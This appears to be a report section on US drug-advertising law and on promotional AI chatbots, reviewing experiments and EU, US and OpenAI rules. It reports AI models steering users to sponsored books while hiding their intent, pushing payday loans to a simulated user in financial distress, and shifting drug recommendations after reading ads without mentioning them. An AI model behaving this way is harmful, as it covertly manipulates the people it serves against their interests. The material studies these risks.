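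The Court decided *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) on the fourth step. Congress had let pharmacies mix drugs for individual patients without FDA approval, provided they did not advertise particular mixtures. The government wanted to stop pharmacies from becoming unlicensed manufacturers, and reasoned that only a manufacturer would need to advertise. By five votes to four, the Court held that the government could have pursued the same aim without restricting speech, for example by limiting the quantities a pharmacy could make. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the majority that "regulating speech must be a last—not first—resort". The majority also held that the fear of people making bad decisions with truthful information could not justify the ban.

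Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that advertising leads patients to ask for a drug and that doctors often prescribe it. Three years later, the trial that sent actors to doctors showed this was true for antidepressants. But the majority's reasoning did not depend on doctors refusing every unsuitable request, so better evidence on that point would not by itself have changed the result.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) extended First Amendment protection to detailing, in which drug company sales representatives visit doctors to promote drugs. Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and sales representatives used them to decide whom to visit and what to say. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them for it, unless the doctor agreed. Researchers could still use the records. The Supreme Court struck the law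 down, six to three, because it singled out one kind of speaker and one kind of message. The Court held that Vermont could not hinder sales representatives on the ground that their message was too persuasive.

A rule that requires companies to add information is easier to defend than one that restricts what they say. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the government has been able to require factual, uncontroversial statements that are reasonably related to preventing deception, as long as the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. Much of the current dispute over drug commercials depends on whether requiring a very long disclosure counts as adding information or as restricting speech.

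### Why the price rule failed

Companies can also defeat a rule without winning the argument about free speech. In May 2019 HHS issued a rule requiring television advertisements to state a drug's list price if it exceeded $35 a month. According to FDAnews' *OMB takes up proposed rule requiring list prices in TV ads*, PhRMA had objected on First Amendment grounds and argued that the agency responsible, which runs Medicare and Medicaid, had no authority over drug advertisements. PhRMA offered a voluntary alternative in which commercials would direct viewers to websites with the prices.

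Merck, Eli Lilly, Amgen and the Association of National Advertisers sued to block the HHS rule requiring drug commercials to state prices. A federal judge struck it down in July 2019, the day before it was due to take effect, and an appeals court agreed in June 2020. The law let HHS make rules to administer Medicare and Medicaid, and the judges held that regulating what companies tell the whole viewing public was too far removed from that task. Neither court decided whether the rule violated free speech. Congress could therefore still pass a law requiring prices, though companies would probably challenge that too. Patients may not have lost much, since Eisenberg and colleagues later found that adding prices to real commercials did not measurably change what viewers intended to do.

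### The plan to end adequate provision

FDA has firmer legal authority for its current plan, because it would be amending its own advertising regulation. The plan appears in the federal government's July 2026 list of planned rules as "Transparency in Direct-to-Consumer Advertising". It would delete the adequate provision option, which has been in the regulation since 1969 and became practical for television after the 1997 guidance. A commercial that made a claim about a drug would then have to include the full summary of the drug's risks. FDA expects the rule to cost more than $100 million a year.

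The administration says the change ["does not constitute a ban or unreasonable imposition"](#) on DTCA, as Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026) reports. Many lawyers disagree. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) points out that the summary often fills several pages, too much to read aloud in 30 or 60 seconds. Jason Cober, who spent 18 years in FDA's promotion office and is quoted in Eglovitch's *Experts* (2026), thinks that only drugs with very few risks could still be advertised on television. In its own entry, FDA expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising", according to Zywicki. That admission would help companies argue that the rule is a ban in practice and has to pass the *Central Hudson* test, or that it is too burdensome even if courts treat it as a disclosure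 requirement.

The objection that the longer list of risks would inform people less is better supported than FDA's case for the rule. Levy and Wasserstein quote FDA's earlier advice that companies' print advertisements should concentrate on the most important risks and avoid an exhaustive list. In experiments by Sivanathan and Kakkar, adding minor side effects made people rate a drug's risks as less severe. HHS has a fair point that few viewers will go to a website to read the rest. But viewers who don't look up the minor risks are not obviously worse off than viewers who hear them listed with the serious ones.

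Latham & Watkins say it is unclear whether FDA will require the same summary in broadcast ads as in print or devise another, and much depends on that choice. A short statement of the main harms and benefits, with numbers, would fit in a commercial, has some experimental support, and would be much easier to defend in court. But it would leave television drug advertising in place, and the administration may not want that, since Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has called for an outright ban.

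Removing adequate provision could also push companies toward reminder advertisements, as happened in Canada, which would still need no risk summary. Latham & Watkins expects some money to move to print and digital advertising, although it is not yet clear how FDA would treat social media.

Latham & Watkins also advises clients who want to oppose the rule to record what it would cost them, commission economic studies, and work with trade associations on comments and possible lawsuits. An agency must consider significant comments before it makes a rule final, and a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important problem. Companies that can pay for studies therefore have an advantage over patients and doctors, and lobbying totals don't include this kind of influence.

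FDA aims to publish the proposed rule in December 2026, but it often misses such targets. On November 11, Zywicki described the rule as still in its early stages. Once FDA publishes the proposal, the public will probably have 60 to 90 days to comment, and FDA aims to finish the rule in mid-2027. Until then, companies can keep using adequate provision.

### Public Citizen's petition for a full ban

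Public Citizen wants FDA to go further. Its *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026) is dated July 23, and the group sent a revised version on August 11. FDA accepted the petition for filing the same day, a procedural step that implies no view of its merits.

Public Citizen defends a ban on drug advertisements at each step of the *Central Hudson* test. It first argues that the advertisements are inherently misleading and so have no constitutional protection. Even if a court disagrees, it says, a ban would serve substantial interests in informed decisions, the relationship between patients and doctors, and lower spending. It argues that milder measures have failed because FDA acts only after people have seen an advertisement and can't keep up with the number of social media posts. It also says patients would lose little under a ban,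 since they can now find FDA-approved information online, which they mostly could not do in 1997.

The claim that the advertisements are inherently misleading is hard to defend, because people in experiments became more cautious when given figures for a drug's benefits. The claim that milder measures have failed is also weak, because the government has never required those figures or routinely made companies submit their commercials for review before broadcast. After *Western States*, a court would probably ask why FDA had not tried these measures first. Public Citizen's criticism of FDA's slow enforcement is stronger.

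FDA may also lack the power to grant the petition. Section 502(n), which Public Citizen relies on, lists what a drug advertisement must contain. It doesn't mention a ban, and it presupposes that companies will advertise. The price rule failed for a similar reason, because judges thought the agency had claimed more power than its statute gave it. Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King have introduced a bill to ban DTCA in all media, which would solve this problem but not the constitutional one. Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen concedes that the courts could block new controls, but says that ["if the FDA never tries, it's lost the battle before it starts"](#), according to Axios' *Drug ads face new scrutiny at FDA and on Hill* (2026).

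FDA Law Blog's *Bipartisan Push for FDA “Pre-Review” of DTC Drug Ads* reports that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Roger Marshall, a Republican, are pressing for a more modest change that would have FDA review television drug commercials before they air. Congress gave FDA this power in 2007. In 2012, the agency published draft guidance on how it would use the power, but it never issued the rules to put it into effect.

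## How strongly can promotional AI steer people, and do labels protect them?

Economists who study drug commercials have had to rely on events such as an election or a change in Medicare to vary how much advertising people see. Researchers who study AI can vary the promotion themselves by giving one group a chatbot instructed to sell and another group one without those instructions, which makes cause and effect much easier to establish. But most of these experiments are less realistic than the drug research because they last a few minutes, involve small stakes, or test only the AI model and no people.

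### Choosing a book with a chatbot

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) reported that chatbots could influence shoppers without their noticing. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ran a larger and more realistic test in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles, and told them they would receive it afterwards. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

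Each person used one of five versions of the shop:

- **Search placement:** An ordinary search page moved sponsored books towards the top of the results without saying so.
- **Chat placement:** A chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book in neutral language.
- **Persuasion:** Hidden instructions told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** The chatbot had the same instructions, but the researchers warned people that it would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside them.
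- **Concealed persuasion:** The instructions also told the chatbot to hide its intent.

The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of five models. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
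|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Instructing the AI to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 points over chat placement, which differed only in lacking that instruction. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that persuasion nearly tripled the rate under search placement, but that comparison is less informative because search placement hardly worked, since its 22.4% is within the margin of error of 20%. The five models did not differ significantly.

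After choosing, people could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the dollar. But since most people in every group took the dollar even though the average book cost $7.40, few can have cared much about their choice. It is safer to conclude that the chatbots moved people between books they valued about equally. In drug advertising this would be business stealing, and there was no sign of market expansion.

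The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people change their minds. In all three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about five points, from about 35%. Salvi and colleagues call the change modest, but it amounts to roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book. The fall under search placement was small enough to be chance. People seem to mind promotion more when it comes from something that has been talking to them, though the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, may have prompted some of the reaction.

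Effects outside the experiment could be smaller, because participants could not look up the books elsewhere, had only one session, and had almost nothing to lose from a poor choice. They could also be larger, because a real advertiser would match products to customers, whereas the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. The result is good evidence that a chatbot can redirect a casual choice among similar products, but much weaker evidence of how people would choose a loan or a medical treatment.

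### What the chatbots did to persuade

Salvi and colleagues compared how often chatbots used 11 kinds of sales technique when describing sponsored books and other books. When simply told to persuade, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. They also more often tailored the description to the reader (by 65 points), embellished it (43 points) and mentioned the book's popularity (33 points). False claims were rare and appeared only three points more often for sponsored books.

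The models also added caveats or warnings to non-sponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat, perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. These two techniques were the most strongly associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book, followed by personalisation. We can't be sure that the techniques caused the choices, because the models varied them in response to each conversation, and some shoppers may have both prompted more caveats and been easier to persuade. If the techniques did cause the choices, a rule against false claims would leave most of the effect in place.

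The chatbots were less persuasive when they were instructed to hide their intent. They described the other books more fully and personalised less, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. Differences in technique and wording account for more than 90% of that fall. A seller therefore has to choose between strong promotion that some customers notice and weaker promotion that few notice. Even when the chatbots hid their intent, people chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have by chance.

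Research on politics gives a better idea of which design choices make a chatbot persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss political issues with about 77,000 people. They found that training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and giving it better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or giving it personal details about the user mattered less. The most effective methods worked largely by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

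The evidence on personal details is mixed. In a 2025 trial of online debates by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and others, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had about 1.8 times a human debater's odds of winning that person over. In the book experiment, personalisation was also associated with choosing sponsored books. Perhaps it matters more for a purchase, where the best choice depends on the buyer's tastes, than for an opinion about taxes. The book chatbots also relied less on argument than the political ones, using less analytical language for sponsored books than for other books.

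Salvi and colleagues gave their models instructions but did not train them. If training adds as much persuasive power in shopping as in politics, a company that trained a model on conversations that ended in a sale could probably exceed the 61.2% they measured. Accuracy might also fall more than the book experiment suggests.

### Does a label help?

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 61.2% without the label and warning and 55.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Based on the standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a cut of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Persuasion without the label and warning had raised the share about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, so even a 12-point cut would have removed less than a third of the effect. The researchers also ran the two versions about two weeks apart on separate groups of people, though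 they recruited both groups in the same way.

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the unlabelled persuasive chatbot said they had perceived any bias or steering. Those who did correctly named the books it had favoured 80% of the time. The detection score combines the two figures by giving zero to anyone who noticed nothing.

In the labelled version the score rose only to 35.1%, which seems low for people who had read a warning and seen the labels. This may be partly because the researchers asked about bias, and someone who saw the word "Sponsored" might reasonably have taken it for ordinary shop advertising. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people saw which products were sponsored but did not use this to judge the chatbot's advice. The viewers who remembered a drug commercial's side effects without rating the drug as riskier may have made a similar mistake.

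Chatbots can also use a label as part of the sales pitch. In the labelled version, they occasionally presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of its quality or relevance. Their other techniques hardly changed, so the label did not make their advice less one-sided.

Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion in Britain. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers had people discuss political issues in late July 2026 with a chatbot that used the instructions Hackenburg and colleagues had found most persuasive. One group saw an "AI-generated" label modelled on the European Union's design, with a banner that stayed on screen during the chat. Another read a notice disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade them. The notice's effect makes sense, because someone who knows only that they are talking to an AI has no particular reason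 to doubt its motives.

The two experiments may not conflict. Salvi and colleagues also warned people about the promotion, and the warning may have had a modest protective effect that their groups of about 400 people were too small to confirm. People may also resist a chatbot more when it challenges an opinion they already hold than when they are choosing between two novels and have no preference. Neither experiment shows whether people would keep paying attention to a notice after seeing it hundreds of times.

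### Drug advertisements that the AI reads

An advertisement can influence a chatbot's advice even when nobody has told the chatbot to promote anything. This matters for medicines because OpenAI now allows some health advertisements in ChatGPT (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*), and Google may show advertisements for certain drugs in its AI search products (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*).

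In *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026), Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues tested whether drug advertisements change which drugs AI models recommend. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 clinical cases written by doctors. In the main experiment, the model chose one of four drugs for the patient after reading either the case alone or the case immediately preceded by a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The advertisement described the product but contained no request to recommend it.

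*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses when they had read the advertisement and 35% when they had not. In four combinations of model and case, the share was 0% without the advertisement and 100% with it. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure. The researchers collected 258,559 responses in total.

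*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's account in French, reports large differences between developers' models. The advertisement raised the advertised drug's share by more than 20 points for all three of Google's Gemini models and by between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. It had no clear effect on the three most advanced Anthropic models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. That resistance may not extend to direct instructions, because Claude Opus 4.5 was about as persuasive as the other models when Salvi and colleagues told it to sell books.

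Users would have had little chance of noticing the advertisement's influence. In a subset of responses, the models explained their choice in their own words, and only 29.9% of these explanations mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Explanations that favoured the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% in the others. The models also expressed as much confidence in their answers with the advertisement as without it.

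The health risk looks limited, at least in these cases. The advertisements mostly shifted the models' choices among clinically appropriate drugs, and did not clearly increase recommendations for unproven supplements or clearly inferior drugs. That could leave a patient with a higher bill for no medical gain. The shift is also harder to catch, because a doctor who checks the advice will find nothing wrong with it.

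The models' choices may not be neutral even without an advertisement. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five AI models strongly favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and substantially raised spending in a simulation. Years of ordinary marketing could produce this preference if well-known brands appear more often in the models' training text. A study that measures only the effect of adding an advertisement would miss this preference.

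Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues did not test advertisements that appear on the user's screen but not in the text the model reads. They used one advertisement and one question at a time, so we don't know whether the effect would grow or fade over a long conversation, or what would happen if rival companies advertised together. They left out specialised medical AI tools and did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. A patient who followed the advice would still need a doctor to agree, and we can't tell from this study whether doctors would accept a chatbot's suggestion as readily as they granted the actors' requests for a brand.

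### Can users protect themselves?

Labels leave the chatbot's behaviour unchanged and rely on the user to allow for it. Users can also try to change the behaviour by giving the chatbot an instruction. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this while repeating a study by Wu and colleagues, which had found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative.

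In the repeat study, hidden instructions told the model it was an assistant on a travel site that had sponsorship agreements with three airlines. A simulated customer asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Maier and colleagues ran this test 100 times on each of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Then they added a short instruction to the customer's message.

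| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| List the flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
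| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the prompt also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Because the sponsored flight was always the more expensive of the two, that instruction alone was nearly enough to rule it out. Asking the model to ignore the sponsor is better evidence that users can defend themselves, because that request did not mention price and still almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. Asking it to act as an independent adviser was much less reliable and made almost no difference with two of the open-weight models.

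A hidden instruction from the business to serve only the customer cut GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the customer's request for a table cut them to zero. A business with a sponsorship deal also has little reason to give that instruction.

The richest customers were the most likely to be recommended the expensive flight. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 points, while raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most seven. The model evidently responded far more to what the customer could afford than to what the business would earn. This is somewhat reassuring about poorer customers, but rich customers also lose when they pay double for the same journey.

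The results for payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high interest, were much more worrying. Hidden instructions told a general-purpose assistant to promote three sponsors, and a simulated user in financial distress asked it for help. The two OpenAI models mentioned the payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues argue that better-informed users and price comparison sites would not help, because a desperate person is in no position to shop around. They conclude that the developer has to train the model to refuse.

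That argument is plausible but untested, because they did not try the protective instructions on payday loans. Their scoring also counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", including replies that advised against one. They checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few for such a precise estimate. Even if the error were considerably larger, most of the models would still have promoted a harmful product to someone vulnerable. By contrast, when a student asked for help with a maths problem the model could solve itself, GPT-4o mentioned the sponsors' paid study services in only 4 of 100 trials.

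The exact percentages are uncertain. Maier and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether each reply recommended the sponsored flight, and the share that did across the open-weight models was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model was the judge. The effect of the protective instructions varied little between judges. The researchers also queried the models through the programming interfaces that software developers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) argues that such tests are a poor substitute for testing the websites and apps where people ask for product recommendations. Answers there can also change when a user repeats the same question.

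A bigger problem is that users have to suspect steering before they defend themselves against it. Fewer than a quarter of the people who met the persuasive book chatbot noticed any, and the rest would have had no reason to type a special instruction. Maier and colleagues propose teaching people to ask routinely for a comparison table. That could work for flights, which differ mainly in price and schedule. It would help less with a novel or an antidepressant, because a chatbot could fill the table with the same selective descriptions it would put in a paragraph. Nobody in this study tested the instructions against a chatbot told to persuade, which is a stronger push than a mention of sponsors.

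### Keeping advertisements out of the answer

Salvi and colleagues suggest going beyond labels by requiring companies to keep commercial aims separate from the part of the system that recommends products. Their experiment offers some support, since changing the chatbot's goal reduced sponsored choices far more than labeling did. When the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one, less than half the share who did so with the labeled persuasive chatbot.

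*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could build such a system and still sell advertising. The model first writes its answer without any sponsor's involvement. Advertisers, who never see the user's question, have already submitted finished advertisements and bid to appear beside broad topics, such as hotels or airlines. The system estimates how well each topic fits each gap between passages of the answer, runs an auction, and inserts the winning advertisements without changing the answer. The company can check every advertisement in advance and mark exactly where it begins and ends.

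The design also addresses what people say they dislike. In an April 2025 survey by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% of participants considered advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4.2% acceptable, and many worried about hidden influence on advice they trusted. The survey had 48 participants, so it gives only a rough idea of the objections.

Other engineers are making advertisements harder to separate from the answer. In *PILA*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that rewrites any chatbot's finished answer to include a product. A numerical setting lets the operator make the promotion more or less prominent without retraining the model. The model tags the sponsored passage, so an operator could still label it, but the passage is meant to blend in. The researchers measured success with scores from an AI judge, which don't show whether human readers would recognise the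 promotion. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Zelch and colleagues in which people found such blended advertisements difficult to recognise.

Companies can blend advertisements into a model's answers without making the answers much worse. An early study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that models instructed to include advertisements performed only about 2% worse on certain standard tests. Users are unlikely to notice a drop that small, so complaints about poor answers would do little to discourage the practice.

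Separating advertisements from answers may also fail when a conversation continues. Xu and colleagues' method keeps advertisements out of the model's first answer, but people usually ask follow-up questions, and chatbots read the earlier conversation before replying. If that conversation included the advertisements, the second answer could shift towards the sponsor, as the drug recommendations did when Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues put an advertisement before the question. A company could avoid this by removing the advertisements before the model reads the conversation. Users could not see whether it had done so, but an auditor could check by comparing the model's answers with and without the advertisements.

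## What rules govern persuasive and promotional AI now?

The European Union and the United States both generally let companies use AI, including chatbots, to sell things to the public if they meet certain conditions. By analogy with drug advertising, both regimes are permissive. The EU sets more conditions, and its ban on advertising prescription drugs to the public applies to chatbots as it does to television. Some of the strictest rules on the advertisements that ChatGPT users see come from OpenAI, which has revised them seven times since March 2026.

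### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2, 2025. One ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and if the decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. Companies that break either ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

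The ban's significant-harm condition excludes most selling. The chatbots in the book experiment steered many people without their noticing, but ending up with a second-choice novel isn't a significant harm. The payday loan test, which simulated a user in financial distress, comes closer to meeting the condition.

The Act prohibits manipulation only where it leads, or is likely to lead, to significant harm. The legal scholar Théo Antunes, whose analysis PPC Land reports, oversimplifies this by saying that the Act allows influence and strictly prohibits manipulation. Antunes distinguishes persuasion by logical reasoning from manipulation, deception, coercion and exploitation, but also notes that persuasion and manipulation work through similar mechanisms, and that often we can tell which one occurred only afterwards. A regulator would therefore struggle to stop a manipulative sales chatbot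 before it had done damage.

The Act's transparency duties, in Article 50, began to apply on August 2, 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks, but did not propose delaying the duty to identify chatbots. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is lower, at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

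Neither duty requires a chatbot to reveal who is paying for its advice. In the British experiment on political persuasion, telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did make it less persuasive, but Article 50 requires only a notice that it is a chatbot.

An older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bars traders from hiding the commercial intent of what they tell consumers. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes paid editorial content not identified as paid and, since a 2019 amendment, search results that do not disclose payment for a higher ranking. A chatbot's operator would very probably break this law if the chatbot named one antihistamine first because the maker had paid, and the operator didn't say so. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a "search result", but the general rule against hidden commercial intent would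 apply anyway.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would turn the directive's substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state and add nearly twenty specific duties on digital practices. Two days before the proposal, Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported that a draft would ban ten manipulative designs outright.

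The proposal's effect on chatbots is uncertain. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and national governments have not yet taken positions on it, and the Commission's 2008 proposal on medicines information failed at that stage. The 2005 directive will therefore remain the main EU law on hidden promotion for some time.

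### The United States

US federal law has no rule written for promotional AI, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC has long considered a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. It has applied this test to paid endorsements and to advertisements disguised as articles, and could also apply it to an AI recommendation that a sponsor secretly paid for.

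The FTC can also hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI tells users that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive even though no law required OpenAI to make it. But the FTC, like the FDA, usually acts after consumers have seen the promotion, and it would first have to discover that advertisements were influencing the answers.

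Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in January 2026, before the advertisements began, objecting to the use of intimate conversations to target advertising (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He also cited a 2023 paper in which FTC staff advised marketers not to blur advertising with other content that children see. Neither the letter nor the staff paper binds OpenAI.

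Several states have gone further than Congress, mostly by requiring disclosure:

- **California** has since 2019 prohibited anyone from using a bot to sell something while deliberately misleading people about whether it is a bot. A seller that discloses the bot is safe.
- **Utah** passed a law in 2025 on mental health chatbots. If such a chatbot promotes a product during a conversation, the company must clearly identify the advertisement and any sponsorship. The company also may not use what a person tells the chatbot to choose or tailor advertisements.
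- **Maine** requires businesses to tell consumers about a chatbot if a reasonable person might think it was human.

Utah's law comes closest to regulating promotional AI specifically, but it covers only one kind of chatbot. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests building on another California law, SB 942, which requires disclosures for AI-generated content. SB 942 would be a limited foundation because it covers images, video and audio, while most chatbot promotion is text. State laws may also face federal challenges, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

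FDA has issued no guidance on drug promotion by AI. Its existing rules still apply when a manufacturer pays for the promotion, so a company that bought a favourable mention of its drug in a chatbot's answer would have to give the drug's risks as well as its benefits. FDA has not explained where in a conversation the risks should appear, or whether a manufacturer would be responsible for every reply from a chatbot on its own website. If a general chatbot recommends a brand and nobody has paid for the recommendation, FDA's advertising rules don't apply, for the same reason that they may not apply to online clinics.

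Small advertisements beside an AI answer raise the same problem as the search advertisements FDA objected to in 2009, because a sponsored card with a title, a short description and a link has little room to describe risks. Unless the format changes, the safest choice for a drug company is a reminder advertisement, which leaves out the risks.

### How courts have treated chatbot output

Any new US restriction will raise the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. Courts have given only early and partial answers.

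The most direct ruling on whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output came in a lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

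In another case, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes. The ruling did not settle the constitutional question, but it shows that a disclaimer can protect the company as well as the user. A "Sponsored" label could do the same, even if users give it little weight.

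Courts are more willing to protect AI-made content when a person is clearly the speaker. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. The Supreme Court took a related view in 2024 when it treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expressive. It did not decide whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

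If judges follow this reasoning, deliberate promotion has a stronger claim to be speech than accidental bias, because a company that instructs a chatbot to praise a brand has chosen a message, while nobody chose the preference for famous brands that models pick up from training text. But a deliberate sales message would be commercial speech. Under the tests courts apply to drug advertising, a labelling rule for sponsored answers would probably survive, and a ban on all AI promotion probably would not.

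### OpenAI's advertising rules

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company limited them to logged-in adults on its two cheapest plans, Free and Go, and promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics, but it loosened that restriction within about two months, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* and the report by Southern.

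| 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI publishes its first detailed advertising policies |
| April | It stops blocking advertisements by default in conversations that seek medical, legal or financial advice |
| May | It explains how it reviews advertisements and deals with violations |
| July | It lists the kinds of health and financial advertiser it may approve in the United States |
| August | It bars advertisements for individual jobs and homes, then opens US legal services to licensed professionals |
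| September | It reserves the right to refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests or competitive position |
| November | It adds detail on sensitive conversations and on advertisers' duties |

OpenAI approves health advertisers in the United States case by case, in nine categories that include health insurance, dental services, dietary supplements, medical tests, hospitals and disease-awareness campaigns. The list dates from July, although Southern's report drawing attention to the opening for health advertisers came out in August. Prescription drugs are not on the list, and OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also exclude them from its shopping features. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits all health advertising.

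OpenAI's US policy therefore resembles European drug law more than American drug law. A drug company can pay to raise awareness of a disease but cannot name its drug. OpenAI also bars advertisements from government bodies, including public service announcements. This is odd from a public health standpoint, because a drug company could run a campaign about depression in ChatGPT but a health department could not.

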